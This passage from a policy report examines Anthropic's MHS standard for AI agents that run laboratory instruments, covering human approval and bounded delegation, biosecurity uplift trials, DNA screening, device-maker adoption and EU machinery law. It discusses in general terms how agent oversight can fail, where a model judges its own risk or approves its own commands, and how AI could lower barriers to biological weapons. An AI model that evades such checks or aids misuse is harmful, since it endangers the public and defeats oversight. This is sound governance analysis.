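In one decision at Carnegie Mellon, the agent judged whether a measurement was good enough, used up a fresh plate and changed the concentration range. A laboratory could permit each of these separately. The published accounts don't explain how the team set the agent's limits, such as how many plates it could use before it had to ask someone.

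Requiring approval for every step can leave an experiment waiting all night for an answer, as happened at QuEra. Even rare questions can make such pauses common. If a machine runs 200 experiments a night and each has a 1% chance of prompting a question, about 87% of nights will include at least one pause.

Claude's caution at QuEra was also a limited safeguard, because Claude itself decided which actions were risky enough to need confirmation. MHS works with any company's model, and another model might request confirmation less often. Fixed software could instead block certain commands until a person approved them, regardless of how the model rated the risk. The proposed Lab Agent Protocol requires this for hazardous actions, but no published description of MHS mentions an equivalent.

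Too many requests can also make approval meaningless, because people start approving by reflex. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that human approval is meaningful only if the person sees the relevant evidence, has time to judge it, understands the alternatives and can actually refuse. A 3 a.m. message that reads "Continue?" and doesn't include the data fails most of these conditions.

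People can contribute more by reviewing the direction of the work. QuEra credits Evgeny Ostroumov, the project's laser specialist, with stopping Claude more than once from putting effort into ideas that looked right but were wrong. No device limit would have caught those mistakes, and someone reviewing only individual commands would probably have approved them.

The alternative that *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* favours is bounded delegation. The laboratory approves a procedure and a budget in advance, and the agent asks only when it wants to depart from them. For a dilution experiment like Carnegie Mellon's, the rules might look like this invented set:

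| Decision | Agent may decide | Agent must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Top concentration | 50 to 200 µg/mL | Any other value |
| Extra plates | One | A second |
| Reason for discarding a plate | Readings at the reader's maximum | Any other reason |
| Material | Dye | A drug or a patient's sample |

Carnegie Mellon's agent could have repeated its experiment under these rules without waking anyone, but it would have had to stop if the second plate also failed. Ordinary software can enforce most of these rules, since it can count plates and compare concentrations without relying on the model. QuEra could have used a similar rule to hold risky ideas until morning while Claude tested others.

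It is hard to decide in advance what counts as a departure, because the most serious problems may be ones that nobody expected. But the current way of working also has faults, such as when Zihao Song's plate changes at four in the morning depended on a person who was probably tired. Bounded delegation is the better choice where mistakes do little harm, as with dye, but if a sample can't be replaced, it is better to wait for an answer, even if that means losing a night.

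### Access to the preview

Forlini said a "handful" of laboratories and manufacturers had early access. Others now have to apply and join a waiting list. According to Strands Agents, access is limited while Anthropic and Janelia validate the safety design. Amazon Web Services is giving participants a private version of its robotics library during the preview. Participants don't get every driver, however; MBF Bioscience wasn't offering its ScanImage driver to customers or partners. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain how it chooses among applicants or which experiments they may not run.

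Restricting access to MHS keeps an unfinished safety design away from people who might trust it too much. It also lets Anthropic change how drivers describe their limits while there are still few drivers to rewrite. It does much less to stop someone with bad intentions, including someone who wants to misuse biology. Anthropic notes that many developers already use Claude Code with individual pieces of equipment, which doesn't require MHS.

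Anthropic has promised to build more safety evaluations with its launch partners and to release findings from the preview when it makes MHS open source. It is also developing a "physical safety roadmap", which it says will strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse. Nothing from either effort appears to have come out since the preview opened in August. On 20 November 2026, the announcement still described the roadmap as in development.

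The roadmap might resemble Anthropic's existing *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals in four areas: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The version available in June 2026, before MHS, has no separate area for physical equipment. Its safeguards section covers dangerous uses of Anthropic's models, which could include operating a machine, but not most accidents that could happen in a laboratory.

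Open release will also reduce what Anthropic can enforce. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who misuses Claude, but it can't do this to someone who connects MHS to another company's model or to one running on the user's own computer. The drivers' limits would still apply in those cases, unless the user removed them. A roadmap based mainly on Anthropic's enforcement would therefore leave much of the enforcement to laboratories, instrument makers and other AI companies.

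### Testing before release and outside scrutiny

Anthropic has good reason to test MHS with a small group first. A mistake can injure someone or destroy expensive equipment, and Anthropic can't recall an open standard once people have copied it. The trials have also produced useful lessons. At Genentech, for example, Claude had trouble with foam, which wasted some protein.

The weakness of this approach is that the testers aren't independent. Anthropic chose the launch partners, who are helping to build the evaluations, and several of them sell products that will support MHS. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports a search for an independent security evaluation that found none. Without a published security model, outside experts can't check whether the design is sound, even on paper.

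This problem is worse if Anthropic publishes the findings only when it releases the standard, because outsiders will then see the design and the evidence for it at the same time. Instrument makers will already have built drivers by then, and changing how MHS handles permissions or limits would mean rewriting those drivers.

Anthropic could publish a draft of the specification and its security model now and still restrict the software. Keeping them private hasn't stopped some developers from starting unofficial projects based on the announcement alone. These may copy the simple read and write commands but get the safety limits wrong, because Anthropic hasn't published how the limits work. The main objection to publishing is that anyone with a coding agent could turn the draft into a working version, which would defeat the purpose of a limited preview. If Anthropic still prefers to keep the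 draft private, it could admit independent security researchers to the preview and let them publish what they find.

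## Whether AI-run laboratories weaken a barrier to biological weapons

Limiting access to the preview does little to stop someone who wants to misuse biology. How much this matters depends on how much the difficulty of laboratory work has kept people from making biological weapons, and on how much of that work an agent could do. Biosecurity researchers don't appear to have published an assessment of MHS. They have tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work, and some have begun to write about automated laboratories. Any conclusion about MHS is an inference from that research and from early trials of the standard.

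### The argument from tacit knowledge

Information about dangerous pathogens has been in libraries for decades, yet very few groups have used it to make weapons. This is partly because few people want to, and partly because wet-lab work requires equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the strongest historical case that expertise and the way people organise the work matter more to a bioweapons programme than published information or materials. She examines state programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The states had large budgets, many scientists and legal access to pathogens, but still needed years to get reliable results. Aum Shinrikyo had money and some trained scientists, but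 its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Much of the expertise belonged to teams rather than individuals, so documents alone couldn't transfer it. Secrecy also slowed the work, because people who can't talk freely to colleagues take longer to find out what went wrong.

The strongest reply is *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn to pipette in days or weeks, whereas diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of expert judgement may not stop anyone. State programmes wanted weapons that worked predictably on a large scale, a higher standard than some attackers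 would need.

Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are within reach. They note that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of these students had teachers and a working laboratory. Someone acting in secret would have neither, though a language model might be able to do the teaching.

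### Trials with novices

Early in 2025, models began to outperform biologists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that such scores are hard to interpret because models quickly reach the top of each published test, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skill, and because the tests leave out many of the complications of real work.

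The largest laboratory test of whether AI helps novices with biology is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

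Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

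The intermediate results slightly favoured the group with language models. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps staff tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

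Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show details that are difficult to convey in text, such as how hard to tap a flask or what healthy cells look like. But more than half of the participants without a model could grow cells, so this skill was less of a barrier than the team had expected.

Two other studies give a rough idea of what the trial might have missed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The pilot found a difference in the model's favour, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about a quarter of the time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*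 (Zhang, 2026) reports that models helped far more in a study done only on computers.

| Study | Setting | Result with a model | Result with the internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory, mid-2025 models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices, laboratory, OpenAI's o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded on the first attempt | 1 of 5 |
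| Zhang | Novices, computer tasks, several models | 4.16 times as accurate | Baseline |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests in Zhang's study that had expert scores. Models helped novices a lot on screen but only a little at the bench, which is consistent with practical skill being the bottleneck. But models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices were also a bottleneck because they asked poor questions or failed to use good answers. An agent that operates the instruments itself depends less on a novice's questions, so trials in which people do all the work could underestimate what such an agent makes possible.

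### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later examined the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focuses on one core task's planning step, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Under the original trial's scoring, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices. But many had requested more than they needed and then used the wrong things. Only 29 had followed a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

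That is 41% of the people with a workable plan, compared with 16% of everyone in the group. The people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought the rest up to 41%. But if even a quarter of the other 31 had succeeded with a sound plan, the total would have risen from 12 to about 20. Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill were caused by bad advice from the models.

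Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect future trials to show more uplift. The newest model in the Active Site trial, Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, and participants had it for only the last few days. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

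The likely effect on public safety is harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold uplift is well above 2.62, the top of Hong and colleagues' interval. Forecasters had also overestimated how many Active Site participants with models would complete the core tasks, predicting 27%, about five times the real figure.

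### What MHS changes at the bench

Participants in the Active Site trial did the laboratory work by hand, so the trial didn't test anything like MHS. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to predict the effect of models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the trial, expects agents to coordinate several specialist biology tools across a whole project, from scientific reasoning to laboratory work. MHS would give such agents a common interface to laboratory instruments.

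MHS directly addresses some of the novices' difficulties. Pipetting was a required first task in the trial, and so few people initially met the accuracy standard that the organisers added an easier one on the second day. A liquid handler removes the need for manual pipetting skill. Participants also received no information about the equipment. At Los Alamos, an early version of the study used a model that accepted video and audio, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. An MHS reference file lists a device's actual controls, so an agent using it would be much less likely to invent one.

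Anthropic says that much of the information in its drivers has until now existed in manuals, on users' computers or as tacit knowledge. The standard is therefore partly a way to write tacit knowledge down and pass it on, though it mainly captures knowledge of machines. Knowing how a particular organism behaves when something goes wrong is a separate skill, and probably matters more as a barrier to biological weapons.

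The trials of MHS in biology laboratories suggest which skills an agent can replace. SecureBio estimated the learning times in the table.

| Skill | Time a person needs to learn it | What happened in the MHS trials |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without | Robots did the pipetting |
| Running a protocol in the right order | Weeks to months | Agents ran an assay and a dilution series |
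| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | An agent spotted saturated readings, but another mistook foam for a software bug |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years | Agents tuned pipetting speeds and concentrations, while people found the effect of evaporation |
| Diagnosing new failures | Years | No clear example without human help |

The agents did best at the skills that people learn fastest. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that most attempts fail for lack of expert judgement, MHS has so far weakened the less important part of the barrier. If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are enough, MHS could matter more, though a determined person could learn those skills in a few months without a robot.

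All the users in these trials were scientists or engineers working with their own equipment, so the trials didn't measure uplift for novices. An expert notices when an agent's plan is wrong and knows what to check. A novice in the Genentech trial might not have recognised the foam.

Progress on one skill may have a limited effect. Suppose a laboratory project succeeds only if someone gets the equipment and materials, makes a sound plan, carries it out accurately and fixes whatever goes wrong. If the chances of these, invented for illustration, are 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%, and they are independent, the project succeeds 0.24% of the time. Automation that doubles the chance of accurate work to 80% raises the overall chance to only 0.48%. Improvements in several skills are more worrying because their effects multiply. If better models also doubled the chances of a sound plan and of fixing problems,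 the overall chance would be 1.9%, eight times the original figure.

MHS doesn't help anyone obtain equipment or materials. The Active Site trial gave participants a stocked laboratory, so it didn't test whether they could obtain these themselves. But materials may be easier to get than they once were. Anthropic notes that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised reagent kits and easy access to common instruments have removed some obstacles that had unintentionally protected the public.

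### Laboratories for hire

A person who can't afford a laboratory may be able to submit experiments to a cloud laboratory over the internet. Ginkgo, whose automated laboratory ran GPT-5's protein experiments, opened such a service on 2 March 2026, with prices from $39 a run, according to Scientific American. Such services remove most of the cost of equipment and some of the need for manual skill.

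However, using a cloud laboratory also involves another person or company that can refuse the work. The operator receives the order, handles the materials and can ask the customer what the work is for. That makes a cloud laboratory riskier for an attacker than a private one, if the operator checks what customers want to do. MHS could make it cheaper for universities and small companies to offer a similar service, and some of them would have much less experience vetting customers than a large biotechnology company.

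Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run them on instruments. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), the data scientist Stephen Turner points out that people still set up the laboratory, prepared and restocked the reagents, and dealt with a few equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells or animals. The AutoDNA study didn't test novices, but Turner argues that the expertise of the people who build such a laboratory also supports users who have none.

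AutoDNA runs each program in a simulation before sending it to the machines, which can catch errors such as measuring a sample that isn't in the instrument yet. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist quoted by Turner, said that "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and called for laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, agreed that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments.

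Zou's distinction applies to MHS too. A driver that receives a command to move 50 microlitres from one well to another can check that the pipette holds that much, but the command is the same whether the well contains dye or something dangerous. The limits and interlocks in MHS drivers therefore protect equipment and people nearby much better than they prevent misuse. To detect misuse, someone has to examine the whole experiment, including the materials and who requested it.

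Checking an experiment for hazardous work before it runs is easier in some systems than in others. Ginkgo's validation program, for example, could have checked GPT-5's designs for hazardous work as well as for physical errors. An agent using MHS can choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so there may be no complete plan to check in advance. Anthropic hasn't described any feature of MHS that enforces bounded delegation, which would require such a plan.

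### Safeguards in the model and in the laboratory

AI companies also try to stop misuse inside their products. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic's assessments acknowledged that its Claude Fable 5 model could significantly help a malicious person. The company blocks dangerous biology questions, answers harmless ones, and has a separate approval process for researchers whose work falls in between.

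Sorting people this way is difficult. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, who says that users don't announce such a plan "in a comic book kind of way". A question about how to keep cells alive could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or someone who intends harm. If Anthropic blocks too much, it loses legitimate scientists, who are among the intended users of MHS.

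These safeguards don't apply when a user connects MHS to another model, which may have weaker restrictions. Claude also can't check what a person has put in a tube, so if a user labels a sample as harmless, Claude has to rely on the label unless an instrument reading suggests it's wrong.

Restricting MHS to Claude would probably not help much, because other capable models can control instruments without it, and scientists would be less willing to adopt a standard that tied them to one AI company. A better response is to put some checks at the laboratory, the cloud service, and the companies that sell biological materials, where they apply whichever model is in use.

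An MHS driver can log every command, so an institution could check what its instruments did against the experiments it had approved, more fully than manual work allows. Turner recommends recording who authorised each experiment and testing whether the complete system detects prohibited work. These measures would help mainly at institutions that want to prevent misuse, because a person who owns the instruments can delete the logs or ignore the standard.

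### Screening DNA orders in late 2026

The most developed of these outside checks is screening by companies that make DNA to order. Screening means comparing an ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer is legitimate. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies began to act after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary.

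Support for compulsory screening grew in 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, among others. US Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted the signatories' warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. The AI companies have an interest in compulsory screening because it places much of the work on another industry, but leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed the letter.

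On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the main rules:

- People and organisations with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers.
- The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, and verify their customers.
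- They must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards and test the screening systems with simulated attacks. The earlier 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, a covered synthesiser must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. This check works the same way whether the request comes from a person, Claude or another model. If a manufacturer added MHS support to such a machine, the driver would need to keep this check, so that an agent could request a sequence but not approve it.

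The policy's largest gap is that it binds only people and organisations that take federal money. NTI notes that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. It wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. A later administration could also change the current rules, because they are executive policy.

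Screening has technical weaknesses too. The funder Sentinel Bio says that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because there are new ways to build genomes from short pieces (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also expects that agents' abilities will make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers improve those methods. One of Sentinel's goals for 2030 is to get more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. It also reports that nobody seems to be working full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

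Other countries' rules matter because DNA is easy to ship. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers want access to American customers. Those rules would have little effect on a supplier that sells only in its own region.

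Checks on the experiments themselves are at an earlier stage. According to NTI, the new American policy regulates purchases of DNA and synthesisers but places no general duty on cloud laboratories to screen the experiments customers submit. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues announced a programme that will initially cover contract research companies, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. They also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. This may be especially useful for spotting someone who splits a project among several suppliers, since each might see only a harmless part.

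Screening DNA orders can't replace checks on laboratories, because some dangerous projects don't need synthetic DNA. But screening doesn't depend on the customer's level of skill. If agents make laboratory work easier, controls on materials become more valuable, although agents may also get better at finding weaknesses in those controls.

### Accidents and defence

Most people who gain new laboratory abilities from MHS will not want to hurt anyone, but some may cause accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI is likely to bring more people into biological work, including hobbyists and researchers at poorly funded laboratories without trained safety staff. Laboratory accidents are usually less severe than an attack would be, but much more common.

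The limits and interlocks in MHS are more useful against accidents than against attackers, because a careless user has no reason to remove them. For example, a driver could prevent a centrifuge from running too fast for its tubes. It wouldn't detect that a user had failed to wear gloves or had put contaminated waste in the wrong bin. Automated experiments should therefore come with the same safety training and oversight as manual work, even if MHS makes them easier to run.

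The benefits for health could also be large. Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose laboratory set the protein cost benchmark that GPT-5 beat, told Scientific American that AI and autonomous laboratories could help medicines reach patients sooner. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's ability to strengthen biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers outbreak detection and response as well as prevention.

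Some of the early work on MHS resembles what public health laboratories do. Tetsuwan used qPCR to study pollution in a creek, and laboratories use the same technique to detect viruses. According to Anthropic, the diagnostics company QIAGEN built a trial version of MHS support for a machine that purifies DNA and RNA from samples. The support is meant to help laboratories find faults faster and guide operators through recovery. In an outbreak, a hospital that could connect a spare liquid handler in hours instead of weeks might test many more patients.

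Like the risks, these benefits are inferred, since none of the trials involved an outbreak. Hospitals and vaccine developers are well placed to use MHS because they already own the instruments, employ people who can correct an agent's mistakes and can work openly with colleagues. Attackers usually have none of these advantages. However, an attacker may need to succeed only once, and even if an automated laboratory designs a vaccine in days, testing, manufacturing and distributing it still takes much longer.

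## Adoption by device makers, the planned open release and European machinery law

Hospitals, factories and most laboratories buy their machines ready-made. They can use MHS with those machines only if the manufacturers add support or someone else writes the drivers. When Anthropic opened the preview in August 2026, it named ten companies that were working with the standard. Their commitments ranged from writing code to holding talks, and none appears to have made MHS support generally available by early December.

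### What the ten companies have committed to

| Company | Commitment in August 2026 | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Building support into its Strands Robots library | Pre-release version for preview participants |
| Automata | Adding support to LINQ, its laboratory software | One published demonstration, no release date |
| MBF Bioscience | Building a driver for ScanImage | In testing, not available to customers |
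| Tecan | Adding support to its Fluent liquid handlers | No release announced |
| Hugging Face | Adding support to LeRobot | No release announced |
| Raspberry Pi | Adding support to several of its small computers and accessories | Successful tests of a camera driver |
| Doosan Robotics | Testing with its robotic arms | Tests in quality control and multi-robot work |
| QIAGEN | Experimenting on one instrument | Working proof of concept |
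| Universal Robots | Planning to add support | Demonstration with four robots |
| Danaher | Exploring possible uses | Talks with Anthropic |

Most of the companies already writing code sell or publish software. Tecan's commitment is probably the most useful for biology laboratories, because Tecan makes the instruments and wants agents to operate them directly. Anthropic's list doesn't include Hamilton, another major maker of liquid handlers, or the microscope maker ZEISS, but Anthropic presents the list as examples, so other companies may be involved.

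QIAGEN's plans are narrower than Tecan's. Its proof of concept covers only troubleshooting and recovery on its DNA and RNA purification machine. The machine went on sale the day the preview opened, according to 1stOncology's *QIAGEN Launches QIAsymphony Connect for Automated Clinical Nucleic Acid Extraction* (2026), but it did not come with an AI agent.

Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robotic arms that work alongside people, described its test in *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots*. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, received plain-language instructions and four separate robot applications. It found the four arms on the network, worked out how they were set up and got them to pass objects to one another. The company calls this the strongest evidence it has seen that an agent could eventually do a real part of integration work. But all four arms came from one maker, whereas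 a factory usually has to combine machines from several. The arms also ran the same control system, which already had a full programming interface. Universal Robots gave no set-up time or failure rate.

Automata (2026) demonstrated recovery from a common laboratory error. A robotic arm went to fetch a rack of tubes that somebody had misplaced. LINQ detected the error and called Claude through MHS. Claude used cameras to find the rack in a centrifuge and proposed moving it to the scanner and repeating the scan. LINQ checked the proposal, changed the schedule and carried it out, and a camera confirmed that the problem was gone.

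About 80% of the errors that Automata sees with its robotic arm involve misplaced labware. Automata hasn't published a success rate for Claude in fixing these errors, but if Claude could fix a hypothetical 70% of them, the arm would need human help 56% less often.

Danaher's instruments might also get MHS support through LINQ, even if Danaher never writes a driver. Danaher invested in Automata in January 2026, and Automata says two Danaher companies, Molecular Devices and Beckman Coulter Life Sciences, will integrate Automata's software.

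### From a preview to a standard

Before other companies can rely on a specification that its developer calls a standard, they need a public text to write drivers from and a licence to use it, preferably one that covers any patents. They also need conformance tests, so that buyers can check a device maker's claim of support, and a governing body to decide on changes and settle disputes. At least two teams should implement the specification independently, because the second will find gaps that the first filled from its own knowledge.

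| Requirement | MHS in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public text | None |
| Licence | None published |
| Conformance tests | None published; safety evaluations in development |
| Governing body | None announced; Anthropic runs the preview |
| Several implementations | Yes, but within the preview and with access to Anthropic |

Anthropic had not released MHS as open source by then or said when it would. Universal Robots calls the specification provisional, so drivers written now may need changes.

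An open-source release would give instrument makers the text and a licence, but it wouldn't by itself give them a say in the next version. Anthropic controlled MCP for about a year before donating it to a foundation. It could do the same with MHS, but hasn't promised to. A maker that expects to sell and support an instrument for ten years has more reason to care who controls future versions than a developer who can quickly rewrite a web service.

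An unofficial project has already published much of what MHS lacks. OpenMHP is a separate protocol with a similar name and purpose, a public specification and the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes patent rights. Its drivers apply six checks, in a fixed order, to every command that changes a setting or starts an action:

1. The device is in a suitable state.
2. A person has approved the command, if it needs approval.
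3. The interlocks allow it.
4. The values are valid.
5. The agent holds the lease on the device.
6. The device isn't busy.

Only the host software can record a person's approval, so the model can't approve its own request. OpenMHP can also rehearse a whole procedure through these checks before anything moves. However, its developers have tested it only on simulators and imitations of vendors' software. MHS has results from real machines, but outsiders can't examine its text.

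OpenMHP shows that developers can publish a safety design early. It also adds to the risk of competing standards, because a laboratory that writes OpenMHP drivers now may have to convert them when MHS comes out. The conversion might not be very hard, since both protocols store much of the information about a device in ordinary language.

### Vendor lock-in

Jonah Cool's stated aim is to avoid vendor lock-in, which here means a laboratory's dependence on instrument makers. MHS should reduce that dependence, because a laboratory that replaces its camera can keep the rest of its set-up. The laboratory may still have to edit its scripts, since Anthropic hasn't published common names for settings.

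A laboratory can also come to depend on one AI company. MHS reduces this risk by working with any model, but every partner that named its model used Claude. Nobody has published a comparison of Claude and a competitor's model on the same MHS task, so a laboratory can't yet tell how well its set-up would work after a switch.

The Chinese technology publication GeekPark argues in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic，正在抢夺「AI 硬件」定义权*, an article on 华尔街见闻, that wide use of MHS would benefit Anthropic in two ways. Claude would get into devices fastest and gain experience with them sooner, and every connected machine would increase demand for AI models.

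The argument about a head start is convincing while the preview lasts, because Anthropic can prepare its models for MHS before most competitors have read the specification. The argument about demand is weaker, because competitors' models could meet the same demand and a finished script such as QuEra's uses no model.

Anthropic's control of the specification creates a third kind of dependence. The company could add features that suit Claude, or be slow to fix a problem that affects only other models. With an open licence, anyone could publish an alternative version, but laboratories would benefit only if instrument makers supported it. A foundation with several AI companies and instrument makers on its board would be a better safeguard.

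Makers of proprietary software have mixed incentives to adopt the standard. MBF Bioscience could sell more copies of ScanImage if the software became easier to combine with cameras and behavioural equipment, which scientists now connect with their own scripts. Universal Robots and Automata would keep their own software between the agent and the machines, so their customers would still need it. A company that charges for custom integration, or keeps customers because switching is difficult, could lose more business.

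Such a company could also release a driver that lets an agent read an instrument's status and start a stored program, but keeps the detailed settings in the company's own application. The instrument would then have "MHS support", but the customer would still depend on that application, so buyers would need to ask which functions a driver exposes.

### Equipment without a programming interface

Laboratories depend largely on manufacturers to connect equipment that has no programming interface. Alek Kemeny told Forlini that some new products would come with MHS installed, and that Anthropic was helping manufacturers add connections to existing ones. A manufacturer can sometimes add an interface through a software update if the machine has a suitable port, but it has little reason to do this for a model it no longer sells.

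Laboratories have some ways around the problem. A program can operate the maker's on-screen buttons, though this proved fragile in the nanomaterials laboratory. If a machine has only a physical display, a laboratory could point a cheap camera at it and let the agent read the numbers. Raspberry Pi's camera driver might be useful for this, although the company hasn't proposed it. The laboratory would also need a small actuator or a person to press the machine's buttons.

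OpenMHP supports the second option with a driver for instruments that people operate by hand. The agent can tell a technician to set a centrifuge to 3,000 revolutions per minute and wait for confirmation. The driver can block an unsafe instruction, but it can't stop the technician from typing 30,000, so the laboratory still needs the limits built into the machine.

### When a speed limit is a safety component

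European makers also have to consider the EU's new Machinery Regulation, a product safety law that replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Whoever writes an MHS file may have written "a regulated safety component", but the law makes this much less likely than The Next Web suggests. The Next Web argues that a specification that limits a robotic arm's speed performs a safety function.

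The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets several conditions for a safety component:

- It is a physical or digital component, which can be software, of a product that the Regulation covers.
- Its purpose is to perform a safety function, which means carrying out a protective measure against a risk that could increase if the function fails.
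- Someone places it on the market independently.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The product can work without it, or with an ordinary component instead.

If a company sells an MHS driver that limits an arm to 250 millimetres a second, the driver is more likely to be a safety component than the reference file, because it enforces the limit that the file only describes to the agent. The arm can work without MHS, which meets the last condition. The other conditions depend on how people use and supply the driver.

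If the limit only protects a microscope lens, its failure doesn't endanger anyone and the driver falls outside the definition. If it protects people, whether the driver is covered also depends on the arm's own safety system. On Universal Robots arms, that system remains in control underneath MHS, and the MHS limits are an extra layer that can stop the agent earlier, so their failure might not endanger anyone. But if a factory removed the fence around an arm because the driver kept it slow, the workers' safety would depend on the driver.

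Many MHS drivers don't meet the condition about the market. A driver that an arm's maker supplies as part of the arm isn't a separate product, and the maker has to assess the two together. A laboratory that sets a limit on its own arm hasn't placed anything on the market, although national rules on workplace safety still apply. A company that offers a driver as a separate download could meet the condition even if the download is free, because the Regulation covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. A university that publishes its drivers for other researchers probably wouldn't meet the condition.

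Anthropic's specification is not a component of any machine, so publishing it shouldn't make Anthropic a maker of safety components. Anthropic could become one if it also published a ready-made driver with limits meant to protect people.

### Laboratories as manufacturers

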